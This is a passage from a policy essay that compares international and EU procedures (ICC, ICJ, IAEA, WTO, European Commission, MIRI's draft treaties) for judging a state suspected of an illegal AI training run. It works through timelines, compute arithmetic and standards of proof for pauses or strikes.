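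Intent is the harder requirement. Under Article 30, the accused must mean to cause the deaths or be aware that they will happen in the ordinary course of events. The ICC's judges read this awareness test as requiring near certainty, so recklessness is not enough. Pearce cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance that AI with the wrong aims destroys humanity within a century. A developer who accepted that figure and carried on would be taking an appalling risk, but would believe that the catastrophe probably would not happen.

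Public warnings by company leaders would not change the result. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council in September 2026 that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said people could lose control of their future, The Indian Express reported. These statements show awareness of a risk, but if courts treated them as evidence of intent, executives would stop making them, and governments would lose one of their few sources of candid warnings.

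MIRI's drafts presume that unauthorised training above the limit aims at superintelligence. A council could use this presumption against B as a state, but a criminal court would have to ignore it because the Rome Statute forbids judges to shift the burden of proof to the accused.

The proposal therefore fails under existing law, but states could make the training itself a new offence. The prosecutor would have to prove that the accused knowingly trained a model above the limit without permission, but would not have to prove that there were victims or any intent to kill. If states added the offence to the Rome Statute, however, it would apply only to members that accepted it, and the United States and China are not members.

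National criminal law is a more realistic way to prosecute AI developers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires every party to make the banned acts crimes under its own law. The treaties on hijacking and torture go further and require a state that finds a suspect on its territory to prosecute or extradite him. An international court can judge a state that does neither. Belgium sued Senegal at the ICJ in 2009 because it had not tried or extradited Hissène Habré, a former dictator of Chad accused of torture. The ICJ ruled against Senegal in 2012, and a special court in Dakar convicted Habré in 2016.

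Such a rule would leave directors who fled B with fewer places to hide, without requiring any state to join the ICC. The rule could deter directors, but it would not interrupt a training run.

### A tribunal for both states and companies

*A Narrow Path*, a plan promoted by the campaign group ControlAI, would first block the development of superintelligence for twenty years. It then calls for international institutions strong enough to withstand rogue developers and rivalry between states. Such a long agreement is a reason to use judges with fixed terms, because a council's view of the rules may change with every election. But governments can leave a court without judges by blocking new appointments, as happened with the WTO's Appellate Body.

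Llerena (2024) distinguishes safety from accountability as aims of a global regime for high-risk AI. Courts are better suited to accountability because they can establish afterwards who was responsible and what the company owes. Safety may require someone to act while an AI system is still being trained or run.

The law of the sea has a court that hears cases involving both states and companies. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may mine the deep seabed only with a contract from the International Seabed Authority and the sponsorship of a member state. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of judges in Hamburg, can hear disputes between the company, the Authority and states. The judges may not replace the Authority's policy choices with their own. In a 2011 advisory opinion, they held that a sponsoring state must take reasonable steps to make the company obey the rules,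 but is not automatically liable if the company breaks them.

An AI agreement could work the same way. A company planning a large training run would need a sponsor and a licence from the agency, and would accept the tribunal's jurisdiction in return. If the company then broke the limit in B, the judges could rule against the company for the run and against B for careless supervision, on different evidence. The arrangement would not cover a company that never applied for a licence, so B would be the only possible defendant.

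The same convention also shows what happens when a powerful state rejects the judges. Its members accept in advance that others can take them to arbitration over many kinds of dispute. The Philippines took China to arbitration, and in 2016 the arbitrators unanimously rejected China's broad claims in the South China Sea. China's foreign ministry called the ruling "nothing but a scrap of paper". *China's maritime playbook for AI* (Browne, 2026) points out that the Chinese coast guard was still firing water cannon at Philippine boats ten years later. The United States never joined the convention, and in 2025 Trump ordered his officials to prepare US licences for mining the deep seabed.

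Browne sees no prospect of an arms control agreement on powerful AI models, because China would regard one as containment. In an essay summarised by Homeland Security News Wire, the American political scientist Matthew Kroenig calls cooperation with China on AI control a fantasy and wants Washington to win the race first.

Some international lawyers are more hopeful. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that the company leaders' warnings make work on international legal rules urgent. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that states can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that outsiders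 can verify and independently audit.

The need for a court depends partly on the two governments' interests, which are disputed. If each prefers restraint as long as the other holds back, the main danger is a false alarm, and clearing an innocent state is at least as useful as condemning a guilty one. But if each would rather cheat whatever the other does, a ruling is of little use without a penalty. Tests of monitoring equipment so far suggest that verification is harder today than the optimistic lawyers imply.

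### The European Commission decides, then judges review

The EU already has a working system for judging AI developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates and makes the first decision, rather than a court or a council of governments. A company that disagrees can then go to the EU's courts. The Commission has had full powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

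| Stage | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|
| Notification | A provider has two weeks to report that a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, counted from when it passes or the provider knows that it will |
| Alert | A panel of independent scientists can warn the Commission about a model |
| Information | The Commission can demand documents and fine a provider for false or missing answers |
| Evaluation | It can test the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary |
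| Measures | It can tell the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Review | The EU's judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

Before imposing any fine, the Commission must show the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to answer. The provider may argue that a model above the threshold is unusually harmless, but it has to make that case itself. The Commission can fine for negligence as well as for deliberate breaches, so it does not need to show the intent that a criminal court would require.

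The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are less than four months old, too new for a court to have reviewed a fine. Providers also have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the AI Act. In May 2026, according to LexBlog, negotiators agreed on the first amendments to the Act, which postponed rules for high-risk AI systems but did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

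The Commission has used a similar procedure in competition law for decades, and that record is a better guide to how the system may work. In June 2017, after an investigation of almost seven years, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service and gave it 90 days to change its search results. Google's appeals failed, the last in September 2024. The remedy applied throughout, because an appeal does not normally suspend a decision. A company can ask the court's president for a suspension, which he can grant quickly if the company shows urgency and a serious argument.

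Intel, by contrast, eventually overturned the €1.06 billion fine that the Commission imposed in 2009 over its rebates to computer manufacturers. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022 because the Commission had not properly proved that the rebates could shut out competitors, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2024. The judges do check the evidence, but a wrongly punished company may wait fifteen years for a final ruling. Even a year's delay to a model could cost an AI company more than the fine.

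The objection that courts are too slow for AI is weaker under this order of steps, because the Commission acts first and the company then waits for the judges. An AI agreement could let its secretariat order a pause on limited evidence and have a panel of judges review the order within days.

### Why the EU model is hard to export

Pearce notes that the EU is often an exception to the usual weakness of treaty enforcement. Its regulations bind companies directly, without each country having to pass its own law. If a company does not pay a fine, national authorities must collect it as they would a debt under a domestic judgment. The Court of Justice also has compulsory jurisdiction over the member states. When Poland disobeyed an order about its judiciary in 2021, the Court imposed a penalty of €1 million a day, and the Commission deducted the unpaid sums from Poland's EU funds.

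Governments accept this because they gain a great deal from the single market and would lose all of it by leaving. An AI agreement between the United States and China would offer nothing comparable. No treaty body owes either country billions of dollars that it could withhold, and an American court would enforce an international fine against an American company only if Congress had told it to.

The AI Act also leaves out much of what an international agreement would have to cover. It does not apply to AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Commission can put pressure on a foreign developer mainly because the developer wants to sell in Europe. The EU would have no authority over B's run if B kept the model for its own army.

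*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for states such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members to require testing before release and independent audits from all AI companies that want access to their markets. Each state could apply the rules through its own regulator and courts without waiting for a global tribunal. Twenty countries and the EU have jointly called for AI to stay under human control and raised the idea of a global oversight body, which suggests some willingness to act together, although India, the United States and China did not sign the call.

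Companies could then face twenty regulators with different findings about the same model. The participating states would need a shared panel of experts to establish the facts, or an agreement to follow the first regulator that investigates. They would also have to expect retaliation, since Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies.

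## How long each procedure takes with one suspected training run

The European Commission could spend almost seven years on Google because Google could still correct its search results at the end. B's run in the building near the dam takes two weeks, and B can then copy the model to machines that nobody else knows about. A procedure that takes longer than two weeks can still end in punishment for B, but it will be too late to stop the run.

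### The arithmetic of a training run

By the definition in the September draft on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, an Nvidia H100 chip performs 990 trillion operations a second. Real training runs achieve less, because chips spend time waiting for data. Scher and Thiergart use 40 per cent as an example, which leaves 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip. The length of a run is its size divided by the combined speed of the chips. For 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips:

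10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 3.96 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

| H100 chips | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 10²⁵ FLOP (A and B's limit) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest known run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 292 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years |
| 20,000 (B's building) | 35 hours | 14.6 days | 2 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 146 days |
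| 700,000 | 1 hour | 10 hours | 21 days |

Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, and estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips.

These times could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator would calculate with lower-precision numbers, which doubles the chip's speed, and would use 50 per cent of that speed. Sixteen chips would then reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years instead of five, and B would finish in six days. Chips that answer users' questions may use only about 20 per cent of their speed, so if B slowed its chips to match them and hide the run, it would take 29 days.

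Commercial runs are much longer than B's. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has risen about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, because a developer that started later with better chips and algorithms would catch up. Runs that long leave time for a slow procedure, but a state that wanted to finish training before anyone could react would use more chips for less time.

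### The distance between the limit and the danger

A training run can become illegal before it becomes dangerous. Suppose a model is dangerous only if it is trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the limit that A and B agreed to. B's chips would cross the limit after 14.6 days and would need another 131 days to reach the dangerous level. Even the IAEA Board, which took 51 days in the North Korean case, could have acted in that time. If the limit and the dangerous level were the same, a finding one day after the breach would be too late.

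Nobody knows how much training computation is dangerous, and the amount falls as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit set ten times below the dangerous amount would lose its margin in about two years. A single discovery can remove most of that margin. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of seven.

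B's stock of chips would probably also grow. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If B expanded at that pace, it would have 50,000 chips after a year. By then the dangerous level would have fallen to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 131 days would have shrunk to about 14. A procedure that was fast enough when the parties signed could therefore become too slow before the first review conference.

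The parties could restore the margin by setting a lower limit, but they would then have to investigate more harmless runs. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Training either one would be legal under A and B's agreement but illegal under MIRI's drafts.

### The procedures side by side

| Procedure | Who decides | Standard of proof | Deadline on paper | Time in practice |
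|---|---|---|---|---|
| A acts alone | A's government | None | None | As long as A wants |
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | None | None | A veto within a day (Ukraine, 2022); 10 months from report to sanctions (Iran, 2006) |
| IAEA Board | Majority of 35 states | Inspectors' inability to verify can be enough | None | 51 days (North Korea) to 37 months (Iran) |
| Chemical weapons organisation | 28 of 41 Council members | None for the Council | 8½ days to complete a challenge inspection, 30 more for the report | No challenge inspection yet; four years from Syria's attacks to the loss of its vote |
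| ICJ, interim order | Judges | Plausible right and imminent harm | None | One day to ten weeks |
| ICJ, judgment | Judges | Up to "fully conclusive" | None | Two to 14 years |
| ICC, aggression | Judges | Beyond reasonable doubt | Up to six months' wait for the Security Council | No trial yet |
| WTO panel | Three panellists | None in the rules | Six months, or three if urgent | About 14 months by 2015, before any appeal |
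| European Commission | The Commission, then judges | The Commission must prove the breach | None | Almost seven years (Google); 15 with appeals (Intel) |
| MIRI's drafts | Council, by majority or consensus | None | Five days for the accused's explanation; 24 hours for access | Untried |

Suppose that A complains at the end of day 4, which leaves ten and a half days before B finishes.

The Security Council could vote on day 5. If B or an ally is a permanent member, the vote fails and A gains only publicity. If nobody uses a veto, the Council could order a halt that same day, but it took ten months after the IAEA's report to impose sanctions on Iran.

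If a board took as long as the IAEA did over North Korea, it would find B in breach on day 55, when B could be well into its fourth run. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors would enter the building by day 9 and leave by day 12 or 13. They might find the chips being used for training, but their final report could arrive as late as day 43.

MIRI's drafts give A two ways to get inspectors in. If A waits for B's explanation and then turns to the council, inspectors enter on day 10 at the earliest. If A instead asks for a challenge inspection immediately and the council agrees the same day, they could enter on day 5. The drafters concede that the five days for an explanation may be too long. The September draft could also shorten the debate by requiring the council to vote if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours, but it does not specify when the 24 hours begin.

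At the ICJ, A would get its interim order on day 5 if the judges moved as fast as they did in LaGrand, on day 22 at the speed of Ukraine's case, and on day 77 at the speed of The Gambia's. An urgent WTO panel would report around day 115. The ICC's prosecutor could still be waiting for the Security Council six months after B had finished the training run.

So the existing bodies could visit B or order it to stop before the run ended, but those that weigh evidence have never established a breach that quickly. Gathering and weighing evidence accounts for only part of their delay. In Iran's first case, diplomacy took longer than the inspections, and in Bosnia's, settling jurisdiction took longer than proving genocide.

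### What each safeguard costs in days

It is clearer to measure each evidentiary safeguard separately, by the shortest time that an existing rule, court or draft allows for it.

| Step | Shortest time | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 12 hours (chemical weapons inspections) | Punishing B for something it could explain in one phone call |
| Access | 24 hours (MIRI's drafts) | Mistaking a factory or cryptocurrency mine for a data centre |
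| Expert analysis | 84 hours (chemical weapons inspections) | Mistaking permitted work for training, or miscounting the FLOP |
| The accused's reply | 5 days (MIRI's drafts) | Relying on forged evidence, or missing facts that only B knows |
| Deliberation | 1 day (LaGrand) | Letting one hasty or partial person decide, or misreading the agreement |
| Appeal | None before the order takes effect | Leaving an error of law in place for the next case |

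The first five steps take eleven days if done one after another, and A would get its decision on day 15, a few hours after B had finished. But B can prepare its reply while the inspectors work, which shortens the steps to six days and moves the decision to day 10. A council that skipped all of these steps could decide on day 5. The safeguards therefore add ten days if done in sequence, or five if B prepares its reply during the inspection.

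Nobody has tried these deadlines together, and several would probably slip. B would want to answer the inspectors' findings as well as A's allegations, so the judges would need to hear B on the last day. If B used the faster method of calculation, it would finish the training run on day 6, and even the shorter timetable would be too slow.

Dropping notice would do the least harm, and it has some appeal because B could use the 12 hours to wipe its logs. The decider could instead order B to preserve the logs when it gives notice, and treat missing logs as evidence against B. The analysis is the most dangerous step to shorten, since a monitor on 20,000 chips may raise thousands of false alarms an hour. An appeal can safely come later if the first decision is easy to reverse, which is true of a pause but not of an air strike.

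### How sure the decider should be

How much of this delay is worth accepting depends on what the decider plans to do. Let p be the probability that B is in breach. F is the cost of acting against an innocent B, and D is the cost of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and doing nothing has an expected cost of pD. Acting is therefore the better choice when

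p > F/(F + D).

The rule comes from work on criminal trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* credits Kaplan (1968) and Cullison (1969) with the first papers to set standards of proof this way. The version of Kaplan's formula on MIT OpenCourseWare compares the harm of convicting an innocent person with the harm of acquitting a guilty one. Someone who thinks one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

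In the first case, a five-day shutdown, B loses 20,000 chips × 120 hours × $2 per chip-hour = $4.8 million of computing time. Late forecasts and the trouble of restarting are assumed to bring F to $10 million. If a finished illegal model would do $190 million of harm on average, counting a small chance of something much worse, the threshold is 10/(10 + 190), or 5 per cent. Chip records and an unexplained 20-megawatt load could plausibly be enough to meet it.

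Suppose a military strike carries a 5 per cent chance of a war that would cost $1 trillion. The expected cost to A is $50 billion, whether or not B is guilty. Even if A were certain of the breach, a strike against this run could not be justified, because its expected cost would far exceed the harm it prevented.

A strike makes sense only against a much more harmful training run. Suppose a larger run would cause $100 billion of harm on average. Subtracting $50 billion for the risk of war leaves a D of $50 billion. If B is innocent, a strike still carries that $50 billion risk, and it does another $100 billion of harm by killing people and probably ending the agreement, so F is $150 billion. The threshold is 150/(150 + 50), or 75 per cent.

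All these figures are invented, and people who fear superintelligence would put D far higher. If a run might kill everyone, the threshold for a strike falls towards zero, which explains why MIRI's drafters ask only for "credible evidence". They disagree with lawyers about the standard of proof largely because they disagree about D. But D has to reflect the danger of the particular run, and it is small for a run only slightly above MIRI's limit.

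### The cost of waiting

A does not have to choose at once between acting and doing nothing. It can wait for inspectors. If they need five days, and A has no idea how far into its 14.6 days B has got, the chance that B finishes first is 5/14.6, or about 34 per cent. Call this chance r. Waiting costs p × r × D, and A should act immediately only if

p > F/(F + rD).

With the figures above, the probability of cheating needed to justify an immediate shutdown rises from 5 to 13 per cent, and for an immediate strike it rises from 75 to 90 per cent. This assumes that the inspectors can establish whether B is cheating when they arrive. If A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B is cheating, it should seek a shutdown now but not launch a strike yet.

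While the chips are shut down, r is close to zero, so A loses almost nothing by waiting for better evidence before it asks for a heavier penalty. This is the best argument for acting first and judging later, but it applies only to measures that the decider can undo.

Critics of such formulas, starting with the American law professor Laurence Tribe in 1971, have worried that people who use them will neglect values that are hard to quantify. In B's case, one such value is whether other governments will keep trusting the agreement. The formula is still useful for showing that a single standard of proof for every measure can't be right.

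*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2011) raises a more serious objection to simple thresholds, which is that the strength of evidence a court requires also affects how people behave beforehand. A lower standard deters more violations, but it also discourages lawful activity by people who fear a mistake. If a 5 per cent suspicion were enough to shut any data centre for five days, weather services might stop building them. If discouraging lawful activity cost another $90 million per shutdown, F would be $100 million and the threshold for the shutdown, before counting the option of waiting, would rise from 5 to 34 per cent.

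### Designs that act first and judge later

Under the simplest design, if B has not opened the building 24 hours after the inspectors ask, its chips must stop until it does. The decider has to establish only that B did not open the building in time, and does not have to judge the training run. A would have a legal ground for the pause on day 5 or 6, and B could protect its secrets by switching off the chips instead of letting anyone in. A could check the shutdown from outside, because the disappearance of a 20-megawatt load should be easier to detect than the kind of computation the chips were running.

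The rule would need an exception for cases where someone else blocked the inspectors' access. Otherwise, A could bomb the road to the site and then complain that inspectors could not reach it. The rule should also apply only when inspectors are refused entry. If it applied whenever they left unsatisfied, hostile inspectors could pause work at any site.

A standing panel could handle cases in which B allows an inspection but the evidence is unclear. Its three judges, none from A or B, would be on call and could order a pause within a day. American federal judges can similarly issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side. Such an order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to extend it. The person who asks for it normally has to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong.

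The panel's standard of proof should rise with the length of the pause. A 90-day pause costs B roughly 18 times as much as a five-day one, or about $180 million on the earlier figures. The threshold is then 180/(180 + 190), or 49 per cent. The panel could therefore grant the first five days on reasonable suspicion and extend the pause only if the inspectors had found that B was more likely than not to be in breach. Different judges should hear the final case, since those who ordered the pause may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

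A council could also order the pause itself, with the order lapsing unless judges confirm it within, say, ten days. MIRI's drafts treat emergency changes to the training limits similarly, except that the council does the confirming. Governments may prefer to have the council order the pause because they keep the first decision. But if B had a veto, it would block the order before the judges could confirm it.

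National laws that make executive powers lapse without legislative approval have a mixed record. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president must generally end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air operations over Libya past that limit, arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities". In France, a state of emergency lapses after 12 days unless parliament extends it. Parliament repeatedly extended the one declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and it lasted almost two years.

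Given both cases, an AI agreement should start the clock at a time nobody can dispute, such as the hour B's chips were switched off, and should require new evidence for each extension. Enforcing the lapse would be easier than in Libya, because B could switch its machines back on itself. But the rule gives B a reason to keep the panel short of judges, as the United States has done at the WTO, so the agreement should name substitutes in advance.

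The last design is to compensate B for mistakes. If the judges cleared B, a common fund would pay for the lost computing time at the market price, about $4.8 million for five days. If A had lied or withheld evidence that helped B, A would pay instead. Compensation makes a mistaken order easier for B to accept, but it only moves the loss to someone else, so F in the formula hardly changes. It should not be generous, or B might put up a suspicious-looking building to collect the money. It also can't undo deaths from a mistaken air strike.

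### Accusers who abuse the procedure

A might ask for a pause to delay a company in B that was about to release a product, or to let its own inspectors see how B arranges its chips. The security deposit would deter a rich accuser less than a poor one, because $5 million is a small price for a government that spends billions on AI to pay to delay a rival by a week.

MIRI's drafts allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. That cap protects B from constant visits, but a guilty government with more than 20 suspicious sites could get inspectors to use up the allowance on decoys. If every inspection brought a five-day pause, the cap would also be too generous to A, which could keep one site idle for 100 days a year. A limit for each site would be better. After the panel had cleared a building, A could be required to bring a new kind of evidence before asking for another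 pause there.

The United States and China both have large data centres, so each could answer a false complaint from the other with one of its own, which discourages abuse. A country with no data centres doesn't face that risk, and a powerful friend could ask it to complain. When such a country complains, the panel could require some evidence from the inspectors before ordering a pause.

### Great powers that refuse

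A great power might reject the panel when the treaty is drafted, or accept it and later ignore an order, as states have done with about half of the ICJ's interim orders.

A can still learn from an order that B ignores. Suppose that A puts the chance of a breach at 30 per cent, and that guilty states refuse a five-day pause 80 per cent of the time while innocent ones refuse 20 per cent of the time. If B refuses, the chance of a breach rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63 per cent. The other parties would then have a much better reason to stop selling B chips.

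This works less well against the states that matter most, because some great powers refuse foreign judges on principle, even when they have done nothing wrong. If an innocent great power would refuse 60 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the probability of a breach only from 30 to 36 per cent. The agreement would have to make compliance easy enough that an innocent government had little reason to refuse. A short pause with compensation and no finding of guilt comes closer to that than any existing procedure. It is doubtful that the United States or China would accept even this.

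A government might also object that a panel could ruin a negotiation by ordering a pause at the wrong moment. The Kampala rule would address this by letting a council vote to suspend the order.

### Runs that are too fast for any procedure

A state with 100,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours and 10²⁵ in three days. No panel could hear both sides in seven hours, so the decision has to come before the run at sites of that size, as it does for monitored runs in MIRI's November draft. The dispute is then about whether B may start the run, so delay hurts B rather than A.

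Hidden sites can't be licensed, but the parties can slow down training there. If no group of chips outside a monitored site is larger than 16, as in MIRI's drafts, an illegal run of 10²⁴ FLOP on one such group takes between two and five years. Even the ICJ has decided some cases in that time. The limit helps only if B can't combine many small groups, because a thousand chips in scattered buildings could finish the run in little more than a month if they lost little efficiency by working together.

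Scher and colleagues also consider a more drastic way to gain time: having governments dismantle the existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, so a court could take as long as the Bosnia case took and still rule in time. Scher and colleagues decided against this proposal because people would lose the safe uses of the AI they already have.
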